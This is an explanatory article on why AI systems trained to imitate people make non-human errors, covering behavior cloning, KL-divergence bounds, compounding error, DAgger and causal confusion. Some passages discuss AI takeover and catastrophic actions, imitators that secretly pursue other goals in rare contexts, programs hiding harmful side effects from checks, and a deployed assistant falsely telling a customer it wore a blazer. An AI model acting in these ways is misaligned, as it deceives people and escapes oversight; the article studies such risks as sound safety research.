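# Non-human errors in AI systems trained to imitate people

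## What is an approximate imitator, and what makes an error non-human?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which engineers record what people do and train a model to do the same. The person or group whose behavior the model copies is the *demonstrator*, and the trained model is the *imitator*. Engineers build robot controllers and game-playing programs this way, and the largest imitators are language models, which learn from text that people wrote. In practice every imitator is approximate. It copies its demonstrator more closely in some situations than in others, and where the match is loose it may do something that no person would do. Such an output is a *non-human error*. Some researchers expect imitators to be safe because they behave like people, so these errors matter for AI safety.

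### Copying people from recordings

The clearest example is a robot. In *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026) released 134,806 recordings (3,553 hours) of people steering a two-armed robot by remote control through 195 tasks, such as folding a box or pulling a credit card out of a wallet. Each recording pairs the situation at each moment with the operator's action. The situation consists of three camera images (one from above and one from each gripper) and fourteen numbers that describe the state of the joints. The action is where the operator moved the joints next.

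During training, the model receives a situation and predicts the operator's action. An algorithm compares the prediction with what the operator did and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to bring the next prediction closer. Allshire and colleagues ran 200,000 rounds of this, with several thousand examples in each. After training, the model's predictions control the robot without the operator, thirty joint positions at a time, or about one second of motion.

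This procedure is called *behavior cloning*, which is supervised learning on recorded pairs of situation and human action. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) defines it using a dataset D of human demonstrations, a class Π of candidate policies (a policy is a rule that turns a situation into an action), and a loss function L that measures how poorly a policy fits the demonstrations. Training looks for the policy π in Π with the smallest L(D). The formula has no term for whether the box ends up folded, so success affects training only through the demonstrators, who mostly did fold it.

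Many imitators output a probability for each possible action instead of a single guess. Their score is the *imitation loss*, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the imitator gave to what the demonstrator did. A probability of 0.5 on the demonstrator's choice costs about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6. (The robot models minimize a related quantity suited to continuous motion.)

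Language models fit the same description. The situation is the opening of a document, and the action is whatever its writer put next. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, use the term *base model* for a language model trained only on this prediction task. They argue that good prediction requires a base model to learn a great deal about people, since continuing a forum thread well requires some working model of each participant's goals and style. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, points out in *How common is imitation?* that object recognition systems also copy the people who labeled the pictures, and translation systems copy translators, though their builders rarely call it imitation. He worried that such systems might stop working when scaled up, but he did not expect them to become dangerous.

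An imitator can be approximate in two ways. Its actions can be slightly off, or it can match the recordings for the wrong reason. Allshire and colleagues encountered the second problem while teaching a robot to fold boxes. They recorded the original demonstrations with the robot inside a cage. They later recorded corrections without the cage, with a person taking over whenever the model struggled. When they trained on the corrections alone, the model relied on accidental differences between the two sets of recordings and performed worse, whereas a human operator would fold a box the same way with or without the cage.

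### The argument that imitators are safe

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that an advanced model trained to imitate humans would very likely not cause human extinction. Their main argument is that "an advanced imitation learner will likely imitate humans well", and a model that seized control and then let humanity die would be "an extremely poor imitation of any human, and easily distinguishable from one." "No human has ever gained total control over humanity," they write, and even if someone did, "very few humans would accept human extinction."

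Much of the argument's force comes from putting the burden of proof on anyone who predicts a catastrophe. Training pushes the model toward being indistinguishable from people, so they must explain carefully how that push fails (most of the paper consists of replies to six such explanations). Cohen and Hutter do not extend the reassurance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns whatever behavior earns the most reward. They regard long-term planners trained this way as a real extinction risk, because engineers train them to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible. They suggest that regulators could therefore restrict the planners and leave imitators comparatively free. If regulators did this, a good deal of policy would depend on the argument being correct.

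Cohen and Hutter's argument requires only that people, including cruel ones, have not done this particular thing, so the demonstrators do not have to be good people. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) instead attributes the safety benefit of imitation to a system that only tries to produce "outputs from safe humans", and that version of the argument fails if the humans are unsafe.

One can object that nobody has ever had total power over everyone else, so the historical record contains no data on what people would do with it and shows inability at least as much as restraint. That inability may be protection enough if an imitator inherits it, but the literature is divided on whether it would. *Conditioning Predictive Models* finds no reason to think that pure imitation would generalize beyond the abilities of the people imitated. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025)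 disputes this limit because developers train on nearly all written text, not on one person, and then connect the model to tools, fast search and the means to write more software. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a model that copies a handful of operators is very different from one that copies the whole written record. Today's language models copy the written record, so inherited inability is a weaker safeguard for them than it would be for a robot arm that copies a few operators.

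The harder step is from "imitates humans well" to "never does what no human would do". Imitating well is a matter of averages, but a *catastrophic action* is one so harmful that it must not happen even once. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), an earlier paper by the same pair, says an imitation learner can be expected to "mostly only act in the way the mentor would", where the mentor is the demonstrator. If "mostly" means all but one action in a million, the learner is an excellent copy on average, but over a billion actions it still does about a thousand things that no person would do. All thousand might be gibberish or dropped plates, since a takeover would presumably need a long run of competent steps without a single slip. But the average error rate doesn't show which errors occur.

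A single mistake can also matter at a smaller scale. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, observe that one mistake can lead to completely different events from those the demonstrator would have caused. *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* (2022) raises the concern that a robot working among people can injure someone through a small or rare mistake, and that engineers do not understand well enough how pure imitators behave outside the situations in their training data. Average fit also does not always predict performance on the task. Allshire and colleagues found no significant correlation between their robot models' loss on held-out recordings and real-world success, although two other offline measures did correlate with success.

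### What counts as a non-human error

The *human behavioral range* for a situation is the set of actions that people in that situation would take with more than negligible probability. A non-human error is an output of an imitator that falls outside this range. The error is a failure to copy people, so the output need not be bad in any other sense. If a program built to play like a club player found a winning move that no club player would see, it would have made a non-human error.

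Mode switching in robots is a more everyday example. Some operators might turn a mug the right way up with the left arm and others with the right. If a policy follows one method for a second, the other for the next second, and then returns to the first, it produces a motion that no operator would make, even though each part of it came from an operator. Allshire and colleagues guard against this by giving the model the opening part of the motion already under way, so that each new second has to continue the last.

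People often confuse non-human errors with *human-like mistakes*. Chess provides the clearest examples of the latter, because some chess programs are built to play like people. One of them, Maia-2, takes a position and the players' rating category as input. Its objective, according to *Playing Dumb* (2026), is to match human play at that level, including the mistakes. If Maia-2 at its lowest setting leaves a queen where the opponent can take it, as weak players do, it is imitating them well even though the move is bad. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) tested the original Maia for documented human biases and found most of them, including a preference for captures and checks over quieter moves, but not the human tendency to avoid moving pieces backward.

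A base model that receives an abusive forum thread and continues it with more abuse produces a *faithful copy of bad human behavior*. It has made no mistake as an imitator, since the next poster would probably have written more abuse too. Better imitation might remove a non-human error, but it would make this abuse more convincing. Developers who want to get rid of the abuse have to change the demonstrations or train the model toward something else.

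Ordinary disagreement is also easy to mistake for error. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model Maia-3 picks the move a human actually played in 57.1% of test positions, which is a record. A typical position offers more than thirty legal moves. The other 42.9% are not all non-human errors, and the figure doesn't show that even most of them are, because the test compares the model's move with the one move that one player made. Another player of the same rating might well have chosen the model's move. To show that an output is non-human, a researcher has to know what people might have done, and recordings give only a sample of that.

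The definition is imprecise. Counting errors requires a numerical threshold for "negligible". The range also depends on which people we consider, since the lost queen is ordinary for a beginner but almost unthinkable for a grandmaster. Some situations have no human precedent, so there we can only extrapolate the range.

Language models raise a further difficulty because the human behavior they imitate is writing. People write stories in which an AI seizes power, so a base model that continues such a story is doing something people do. But if software then executes the text as commands, the result is an act that no person has performed. Cohen and Hutter answer that a human author's story would not contain a plan that works in the real world, since no human has such a plan. That seems right for total control of humanity, but it is much less reassuring about smaller harms, because people have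 written down many working plans for those.

### Pure imitators and models with further training

Most of the AI systems that people talk to are no longer pure imitators. Developers first train a language model to predict human text, then score its responses and adjust the model to make high-scoring ones more likely. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all current cutting-edge language models as reinforcement learning agents with a penalty that keeps them close to a purely predictive base model. The penalty grows with the KL divergence, which measures how much the agent's probability distribution differs from the base model's.

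So a chat assistant may fail for reasons other than imitation error. The base model might have copied something bad in its training text, or the scoring might have rewarded something nobody wanted. If the developers have made the base model available, giving it the same input is one way to start telling these causes apart. Some developers do this. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* mentions Mixtral as a high-quality, off-the-shelf imitator trained to minimize cross-entropy, which is another name for the imitation loss.

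How strange an error seems is a poor test of whether it is non-human. Marks and colleagues describe a Claude model running a vending machine business that told a customer it was "wearing a navy blue blazer with a red tie." The remark is absurd coming from an AI but would be ordinary from a human shopkeeper. They read it as a sign that the assistant still draws on the human characters its base model learned to predict, and they think later training mainly selects and refines one such character. If so, many of an assistant's failures should resemble those of a person or a fictional figure, and behavior far from anything such characters would do counts against the theory. They do not know how complete their account is.

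Systems trained with little or no reinforcement learning give clearer evidence about imitation itself. Robot policies are the main example. Allshire and colleagues list reinforcement learning among the things still to try on their models, and *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025) also studies general-purpose robot policies that learn by imitation. Even this evidence doesn't isolate imitation completely, because some of these policies start from vision and language models that other developers trained for other purposes.

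Chess comes closest to a controlled comparison. Monroe and colleagues trained two networks with the same basic design on different kinds of game. They trained Maia-3, which predicts human moves, on games between people on the website Lichess. They trained the other network on games that the engine Leela Chess Zero had played against itself. That network made Leela stronger by more than 100 rating points and helped it beat Stockfish, widely considered the strongest chess engine. Both networks learned by copying recorded play, but only Maia-3 learned from people, so only its departures from human play are non-human errors.

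## What does a low average imitation loss guarantee?

Engineers usually judge an imitator by its imitation loss on recordings it did not train on. A low loss puts a mathematical limit on non-human errors, but the limit applies to an average, and nobody can calculate it because nobody knows how unpredictable people are.

### Entropy and error

Suppose half of all operators turn a mug with the left arm and half with the right. A perfect imitator gives each arm a probability of 0.5, so its loss is 0.69. In another task, suppose every operator uses the right arm. An imitator with the same loss there gives half its probability to something no operator does.

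A perfect imitator's loss is the *entropy* of human behavior, which measures how unpredictable people are to an observer who has the imitator's information. Any loss above that is error:

imitation loss = entropy of human behavior + KL(human, imitator)

For a single situation, the last term, KL(human, imitator), is the sum of p(a) × ln(p(a)/q(a)) over all actions, where p(a) is the share of people who would take action a and q(a) is the probability the imitator gives it. It is measured in nats, and it is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. *Scaling Learned Image Compression Models up to 1 Billion* (2025) uses the same equation for image models. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) applies it to text and notes that the entropy depends only on the data, so training can shrink only the KL term. According to *Information-Theoretic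 Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws* (2024), that term has two sources, too little data and too small a model.

Nobody knows the entropy of human writing. Researchers estimate it by measuring how the loss falls as models grow and extending the curve to the level where it would flatten. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) fits this level as a constant and uses the rest of the loss to approximate the KL divergence. *Know Your Limits* (Badger and Neligeorge, 2025) calls accurate entropy estimates from ordinary language models "currently computationally infeasible" and proposes a different architecture for making them.

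The uncertainty matters because the best models are already close to the estimated floor. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates a floor of 0.593 bits per byte for text, using a 512-byte context. Under the same conditions, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Base has a loss of 0.638 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base a loss of 0.682. The losses differ by only 7%, but if the floor is 0.593, DeepSeek's KL is twice Kimi's. If the floor were 0.62, DeepSeek's KL would be three and a half times Kimi's. The paper also tries Kimi's own loss as the floor, which would make Kimi's KL practically zero.

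### The limit within one situation

Suppose someone did know the KL for a situation, and call it e. Suppose also that people in this situation never take action A, while the imitator takes it with probability d. The imitator then has only 1 − d left for everything else. If we deleted A from its options and scaled the other probabilities up to fill the gap, each would grow by a factor of 1/(1 − d). It follows that

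KL(human, imitator) = −ln(1 − d) + KL(human, imitator without A)

The last term cannot be negative, so −ln(1 − d) is at most e. Rearranging gives

d ≤ 1 − exp(−e)

which is about e when e is small. A KL of 0.01 therefore limits the imitator to a probability of 0.00995 on A. Here A can stand for all the things people never do, taken together, and nobody has to list them in advance. If the KL is small enough, this is a real guarantee.

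The worst case allowed by the formula can actually occur. Imagine an imitator that copies people perfectly except that, with probability d, it takes a catastrophic action. Without A it would be a perfect copy, so the last term is zero and its KL is exactly −ln(1 − d). If d is one in a million, the KL is about a millionth of a nat. Over ten million decisions, this imitator takes ten catastrophic actions on average, and its chance of taking none is about 1 in 22,000. To bring the chance of even one down to 1%, its KL per decision would have to be about a billionth of a nat. (These figures treat the decisions as independent, although in practice one mistake can lead to others.)

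No ordinary loss measurement would reveal a millionth of a nat. Kimi's estimated error, about 0.031 nats per byte, is some thirty thousand times larger. The loss also doesn't depend on what the imitator does with the misplaced probability, so assigning a millionth to a takeover raises the loss as much as assigning a millionth to gibberish. The loss doesn't penalize an action more for being easy to recognize as non-human, though Cohen and Hutter are surely right that a person could easily tell a takeover from human behavior.

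The guarantee also depends on how much counts as one "decision". *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) describes an image model that produces noise 99% of the time and samples from an excellent model the other 1%. It gives real pictures at least a hundredth of the probability that the excellent model alone would, so the loss rises by at most ln 100, or 4.61 nats per picture. Losses on pictures of 32 by 32 pixels can differ between models by thousands of nats, so someone comparing losses would hardly notice the change. The formula above still holds, since 1 − exp(−4.61) is 0.99. The increase looks negligible only when researchers divide it among a thousand pixels.

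Text has the same problem. An error of 0.031 nats per byte limits non-human output to about 3% of the probability at each byte, on average. Over a 1,000-byte answer, the error adds up to 31 nats, and the formula then allows something non-human in practically every answer. The true rate is probably far below this ceiling, because much of a real model's KL presumably comes from harmless misjudgments, such as giving a word a 4% probability when people use it 5% of the time, though we can't determine how much from the loss alone.

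### KL in the other direction

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. KL(imitator, human) is the sum of q(a) × ln(q(a)/p(a)), where q(a) and p(a) are the probabilities that the imitator and a human take action a. This weights each action by how often the imitator takes it. If the imitator gives any probability to something people never do, p(a) is zero and the divergence is infinite. For the imitator with one catastrophic action in a million, KL(human, imitator) is a millionth of a nat, but KL(imitator, human) is infinite.

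A finite KL(imitator, human) would therefore rule out everything that people never do. But engineers can't simply train for it, because they would need to know how likely people are to do each thing the imitator does, and recordings of what people did don't give those probabilities. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* says that a small KL(human, imitator) is typically all we can expect from imitation training. It also shows that two small KL divergences don't guarantee that a third is small, using the example of a trusted policy that never takes some action and an imitator that occasionally does.

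The reversed measure also penalizes an action less if people take it very rarely rather than never. Suppose people take the catastrophic action once in a trillion decisions and the imitator takes it once in a million. KL(imitator, human) is then about 13 millionths of a nat, even though the imitator takes the action a million times as often as people do.

### Rare situations

The reported loss is an average over all the kinds of situations an imitator meets. Suppose the average KL is e and one class of situations makes up a fraction f of the total. That class adds f times its own KL to the average, and the other classes add at least zero, so the class's KL can be as high as e/f.

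With e = 0.01 and f = 1 in 100,000, the ceiling is 1,000 nats. The imitator's probability of doing something non-human is then limited to 1 − exp(−1,000), which differs from 1 only after more than four hundred decimal places, so the average doesn't constrain the imitator's behavior in these situations. It could take a catastrophic action 99% of the time there with a KL of 4.6 nats, which would add 0.000046 to the average. To hold that probability to 1% using the average alone, engineers would need an average KL of about one ten-millionth.

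The overall rate of catastrophic actions is still low if the imitator meets these situations as rarely in use as in testing. If they make up 1% of its work after release, the same imitator takes the catastrophic action in about one decision in a hundred. If a situation never appears in the recordings, f is zero and the loss sets no limit there. *Learning with catastrophes* gives the example of a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 mph in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. It says that traditional machine learning typically cannot reliably avoid such events without strong statistical assumptions. To rule them out using an average loss, we would have to assume at least that the car meets dangerous moments no more often in use than in the test data.

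The formula allows errors to be concentrated in rare situations, but it doesn't show that they are. One reason to expect this comes from *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, which considers a Bayesian imitator. Such an imitator weighs many models of the demonstrator by how well each explains past actions. In a new setting, it has to assign meaningful probability to many actions the demonstrator would never take, because it has too little information to rule them out.

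Cohen and Hutter offer a reason to expect the opposite. They consider an imitator that picks human actions in most contexts but pursues some other goal as effectively as possible in a few special ones. They call this "a curiously cumbersome model of the whole dataset", because a simpler model would predict human actions everywhere. This is a good argument against an imitator that behaves perfectly until one chosen moment, but it is less reassuring about an imitator trained on too few examples of a situation to predict what people do in it.

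### When the closest imitation is the wrong one

All of this assumes that an imitator with a smaller error is at least a better one. Christiano questions that assumption in *Against mimicry* on Arbital, a reference site that hosts posts from his blog on AI control. He sees the appeal of a "copycat", an imitator that would never do anything its user wouldn't. But he thinks most realistic systems won't be able to match people exactly in any rich domain, so their behavior depends on how they fall short.

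In one example, a person trains a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds. The other 5% of the time, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can also stack the blocks, but it needs ten seconds. It can fail almost exactly as the person does. If we treat its failures as identical to the person's, then by three natural measures its best imitation is to fail every time.

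| Measure | Robot always fails | Robot always stacks slowly | Robot fails 5% of the time and otherwise stacks slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that robot and person do the same thing | 5% | 0% | 0.25% |
| KL(robot, human) | 3.0 nats | infinite | infinite |
| How often a judge who sees one attempt can tell which of them made it | 97.5% | 100% | 97.5% |

The judge does no better against a robot that always fails than against one that fails as often as the person, so only the other two measures strictly favor failing every time. Christiano doesn't specify a direction for the KL divergence, but his claim holds only if the robot's distribution comes first. If the person's comes first, the KL divergence is infinite whatever the robot does, because the person usually stacks fast and the robot never can.

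Ordinary imitation training would still push the robot toward failure. Suppose it could stack fast one time in a million. The recordings contain no slow stacking, so putting probability on slow stacking does not reduce the loss. The robot gets its lowest loss by stacking fast as often as it can and failing the rest of the time.

The person wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly and successfully. No person in the example ever does this, so strictly speaking it would be a non-human error. Christiano concludes that training an imitator doesn't guarantee that it will do only what its user would do, and that "we don't even want such a guarantee."

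People who record demonstrations by steering the robot avoid the physical version of this problem, because they work at the robot's speed. The problem returns when the model can't learn to do something the person does. In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano imagines a video game in which the human player sometimes collects a star, but the machine can't learn to. A second program learns to tell the two players apart, and the machine is trained to fool it. If the second program classifies any player who collects a star as human, the machine keeps trying to collect stars and may score very few points, even if it could have scored as well as the person.

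In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano proposes fixing this by changing the demonstrations. The person still has to complete the task, but tries to make the result look like the machine's work, while the machine tries to make its work look like the person's. In the earlier examples, the person stacking blocks would slow down to ten seconds, and the person playing the game would stop collecting stars. The method works only if the person and the machine can both do the task in the same way. It would fail if the person could only walk and the machine could only crawl, even though both can move.

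Another option is to choose which features of human behavior the imitator has to match. In one scheme from *Selective similarity metrics for imitation* (jessicat, 2016), a person answers a question with a number, and the imitator fits a bell curve to such answers and draws its own answer from the curve. The imitator matches the average and spread of human answers and ignores the rest. If people answer 0 or 100 equally often, the curve centers on 50. About a third of the imitator's answers then fall below 0 or above 100, and almost none are answers a person would give. jessicat leaves open how safe such schemes are, because an imitator might act dangerously wherever it departs from how a person would do the task.

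### Near by which measure?

Paul Christiano proposed combining many copies of a human-like agent into a more capable system, training a new agent on the result, and repeating the process. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2018) agreed that an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the person, but asked how quickly safety disappears as imitation becomes less exact.

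Exact imitation is attractive because it would avoid hidden side effects. Suppose developers train an AI to write programs that solve a Rubik's Cube. They can easily check that a program solves the cube, but not whether it also does something else, such as using the computer's memory to transmit cellphone signals. If the AI copies a person exactly, its programs contain only what that person would have put in them.

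If the copy is inexact, Yudkowsky asked, "under what kind of distance metric is the imperfect imitation 'near' to the original?" He considered three answers:

- If the imitation is near in the sense that its outputs are numerically close to the person's, he expected the protection to vanish quickly against a clever adversary, who could put a great deal into small changes.
- If it behaves exactly like Paul Christiano "but 5 IQ points dumber", and we know that this is the only difference, the protection is still fairly good. A slightly less clever Christiano wouldn't hide a transmitter in a puzzle solver.
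- If it passes a Turing test, meaning that a human judge can't tell it from a person, the protection is gone. The judge can't detect the hidden transmitter, so the test does nothing to exclude it.

KL divergence is stricter than a Turing test because it also counts differences that no judge would notice. If people never write programs with hidden transmitters, and an imitator's KL over whole programs is 0.01, then at most about 1% of its programs contain one. But small errors per byte can easily add up to far more than 0.01 over a whole program. Even with a low KL, we have less assurance than in the IQ example, where we know what kind of error the imitator makes.

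Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could avoid the question by making the imitation exact, because he thought exact imitation was generally harder than superior performance. For example, it is easier to build a Go program that beats the historical master Shusaku than one whose games a scholar can't tell from Shusaku's. Similarly, a person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. Yudkowsky also worried about how many human samples it would take to detect the errors of a predictor that was rarely wrong.

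Christiano replied that he "totally" agreed and did not rely on perfect imitation, which he considered implausible. He expected his imitators to "mess up all over the place." He aimed to ensure that their mistakes made them less competent without making them pursue harmful ends, which is close to Yudkowsky's IQ example. For this he needed two other tools, *informed oversight* and *reliability*. In informed oversight, a smarter system inspects the imitator's reasoning and detects actions chosen for a harmful side effect. Reliability refers to methods for finding the situations in which an agent is especially likely to cause harm, or for showing that it won't. He called both hard problems but saw no reason yet to be very pessimistic about them. He wrote that if someone convinced him that either was impossible, he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed."

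## How do small errors grow when an imitator acts on its own?

Engineers measure imitation loss on recordings, where the demonstrator's actions determine what happens next, even when the imitator would have acted differently. Once the imitator acts on its own, a small mistake can put it in a situation the demonstrator never entered. The recordings don't show what to do there, so the imitator is more likely to make another mistake, which may take it further from the recorded situations. Researchers call this *compounding error*.

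Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, observed small errors growing in two video games. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a person steered a kart around a track floating in space, and a simple controller learned to copy the steering. The controller fell off the track. Recording more laps didn't help, because the person's laps were all very similar and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the imitator learned from a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a good distance away. The imitator often ended up right against an obstacle and stayed there, because no recording showed how to get unstuck.

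The same loop operates when a language model writes, since each word it produces becomes part of the input for the next.

### Why the cost can grow with the square of the length

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved the classic bound on compounding error. Suppose a run lasts T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Let e be the imitator's error rate in the demonstrator's situations, meaning how often its action there differs from the demonstrator's. The argument has three steps:

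1. Until its first mistake, the imitator is in situations the demonstrator would also have reached. Its chance of making that first mistake at a given step is therefore at most e, averaged over the steps.
2. After the first mistake, e no longer tells us anything about the imitator's behavior. We have to assume the worst, which is a cost of 1 on every remaining step, or at most T in total.
3. The first mistake can come at any of the T steps, so the expected extra cost is at most T × e × T, or T²e.

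An imitator with an error rate of one in a thousand would average 0.1 mistakes over 100 steps if mistakes never led to further mistakes. If it never recovered from its first mistake, it would average 4.9 over 100 steps and 19 over 200, nearly four times as many. Ross and Bagnell's bound for 100 steps is 10. At both lengths, the bound is about twice the average for an imitator that never recovers, because it treats every first mistake as if it came at the start.

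The chance that a run contains any mistake is at most Te, which is 10% in the 100-step example. Compounding makes runs with a mistake worse, but it doesn't make them more likely. In at least 90% of runs, the imitator does exactly what the demonstrator would have done. In the rest, the bound puts no limit on what the imitator does after its first mistake, so it doesn't rule out catastrophic actions.

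### Collecting corrections where the imitator goes wrong

Ross and colleagues' solution is *DAgger* (Dataset Aggregation). Engineers first train an imitator on ordinary recordings of a demonstrator and let it act. The demonstrator then provides the action they would have taken in each situation the imitator reached. The engineers add these answers to the data, retrain on everything, and repeat. Over several rounds, the data come to cover the situations that the imitator's mistakes lead to.

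With DAgger, the bound on the extra cost is roughly uTe, where e is the error rate in the imitator's own situations and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If the demonstrator can recover within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows only in proportion to T. With u equal to 1 and the numbers above, the bound falls from 10 to 0.1. But if a single wrong action can irreversibly ruin the rest of the run, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than for plain behavior cloning.

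The kart controller received one lap of corrections per round. It almost never fell off the track after five rounds, and never after fifteen. In Mario, the best version traveled 3,030 units on average through stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long, and it eventually learned to get unstuck. The gain was smaller in a handwriting task, where the program read a word letter by letter and used its previous guess as a clue. Accuracy rose from 83.6% to 85.5%. Each guess affected only a small part of the next input, so errors compounded less.

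DAgger takes a lot of the demonstrator's time, because in every round they have to say what they would do in situations they would normally never get into. (A later section covers imitators that determine when to query the demonstrator.) The corrections can also mislead the model, as happened when Allshire and colleagues trained their box-folding robot on corrections alone.

### When longer runs need not cost more

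For years, this theory suggested that behavior cloning was at a serious disadvantage on long tasks. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the disadvantage can disappear if engineers train with the imitation loss (log loss).

Let p be the chance that a run contains any disagreement with the demonstrator. The extra cost is at most T × p. Ross and Bagnell's argument limits p to Te, which gives T²e. Foster and colleagues instead limit p using the number of recorded runs. Minimizing the imitation loss means choosing the policy that gives the complete recorded runs the highest probability, so the training controls errors over the whole run and not just at single steps. If there are n recorded runs and N candidate policies, the imitator's expected reward falls short of the demonstrator's by at most

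8R × ln(2N/δ) / n

where R is the largest total reward a run can earn and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The length of the run doesn't appear. With a million candidate policies, a thousand recorded runs and δ = 1%, the loss is at most 15% of R, whether a run has 100 steps or 10,000.

The result depends on four conditions:

- One of the candidate policies is exactly the demonstrator's.
- The policy uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do. If each step has its own separate policy, the length comes back into the bound.
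- The total reward stays below R however long the run is. If every step can earn a point, R equals T, and the loss grows in proportion to T, though still not to its square.
- The demonstrator is deterministic, meaning that they always do the same thing in the same situation.

People don't meet the last condition, since some operators turn a mug with the left arm and others with the right. For demonstrators who vary, Foster and colleagues prove a weaker bound, which shrinks with the square root of n, so halving the loss can take four times as many recordings instead of twice as many. If every step also earns reward, the number of recordings needed can grow with T² again, and in the worst case even querying the demonstrator during training can't prevent this. People probably don't meet the first condition either, because no network is likely to be able to copy a person exactly.

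Foster and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. As the runs got longer, the imitators' performance relative to the demonstrator stayed the same or improved slightly. A simpler experiment with language generation had mostly similar but more mixed results. The demonstrators in the robot and Atari tests were programs trained by reinforcement learning, so these tests don't show how well the result carries over to human demonstrators.

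### Continuous actions

All these bounds depend on how often the imitator's action exactly matches the demonstrator's. That works for discrete actions like words or chess moves, but not for continuous ones like turning a steering wheel. If the demonstrator turns the wheel 12.3 degrees and the imitator turns it 12.3001, that counts as an error. An imitator that almost never matches exactly has an error rate near 1, which makes the bounds useless. For continuous actions, we need to know how far off the imitator is and whether the gap grows.

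Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that an imitator's small errors can grow exponentially when it acts on its own. If an error grew by 5% per step, it would be about 130 times larger after 100 steps and about 17,000 times larger after 200.

The assumptions sound mild. The demonstrator is deterministic and responds smoothly, so small changes in the situation lead to small changes in the action. The machine is stable, meaning the effect of a small disturbance quickly dies out, whether or not the demonstrator is steering. The imitator learns only from recordings and doesn't know in advance how the machine responds to commands. Its action is a smooth function of the current situation, plus at most some random noise that doesn't depend on the situation.

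The proof uses two possible machines, each with a demonstrator who keeps it steady but would destabilize the other. The recordings aren't enough to show which machine the imitator is controlling. Sending no commands would keep either machine steady but would imitate the demonstrator poorly. An imitator that copies the demonstrator well on the recordings destabilizes one of the two machines, and its small errors then grow exponentially. In a simulation of such a machine, random commands eventually did better than every trained imitator.

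Simchowitz and colleagues show that this can happen in the worst case, but they don't show that it happens with most robots. They also show that plain behavior cloning avoids it if the recordings are spread widely enough around the demonstrator's usual path. But if the machine itself may be unstable, they prove that no method that learns only from the demonstrator's ordinary recordings can avoid exponential growth on every such problem.

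The theories don't contradict each other, because they hold different things fixed as runs get longer:

| Result | What stays fixed | Worst-case extra cost when the run doubles in length |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell, behavior cloning | Error rate in the demonstrator's situations | About 4 times |
| Ross and colleagues, DAgger | Error rate in the imitator's own situations, and the cost of one mistake | About 2 times |
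| Foster and colleagues, deterministic demonstrator, reward at every step | Number of recorded runs | About 2 times |
| Foster and colleagues, deterministic demonstrator, limited total reward | Number of recorded runs | Unchanged |
| Simchowitz and colleagues, continuous actions | Average size of the error in the demonstrator's situations | The growth factor is squared |

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyzes two common practices that prevent errors from growing exponentially. Neither needs repeated rounds of corrections.

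The first is *action chunking*, in which the imitator chooses a sequence of actions and carries it out without checking the situation again until the end. This helps because an imitator that reacts frequently can destabilize a machine that would otherwise settle down. Zhang and colleagues prove that long enough chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially if the machine is stable without feedback. Many robots come close to this condition because the imitator only sends target positions, and a separate low-level controller moves the arm to them. The robots in Allshire and colleagues' study, which carry out thirty joint positions at a time, probably benefit from this.

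The second practice is for machines that aren't stable on their own. Engineers add random noise to the demonstrator's actions in some recordings. The noise pushes the machine slightly off course, so the recordings also show how the demonstrator recovers. This works only if the demonstrator can recover from small disturbances. In tests on two simulated walking robots, adding enough noise worked about as well as more elaborate iterative methods on one and more reliably than DAgger on the other.

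### Learning to repeat the last action

An imitator can also fail in familiar situations because it has learned the wrong cue. Suppose a car records the driver's action ten times a second, and the driver switches between braking and accelerating every five seconds. A model that always repeats the previous action predicts the driver correctly 98% of the time. On the recordings, it misses each switch by one step, then copies the driver's new action. When the model drives alone, it repeats its own last action and never switches. If it has stopped at a red light, it will keep braking after the light turns green.

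This is an example of *causal confusion*, which *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) identified as a basic problem for imitators. The model relies on something that tends to accompany the demonstrator's action but doesn't cause it. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the *copycat problem* when the model relies on the previous action, and describes it as widespread among imitators that receive a history of recent observations. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) note in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* that causally confused imitators have a low loss on recordings but perform poorly once they act for themselves.

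Giving an imitator more information can therefore make it perform worse. The Mario controller's inputs included its own last six actions, and copying them may have helped keep it stuck. However, Ross and colleagues attribute the problem only to the missing recordings.

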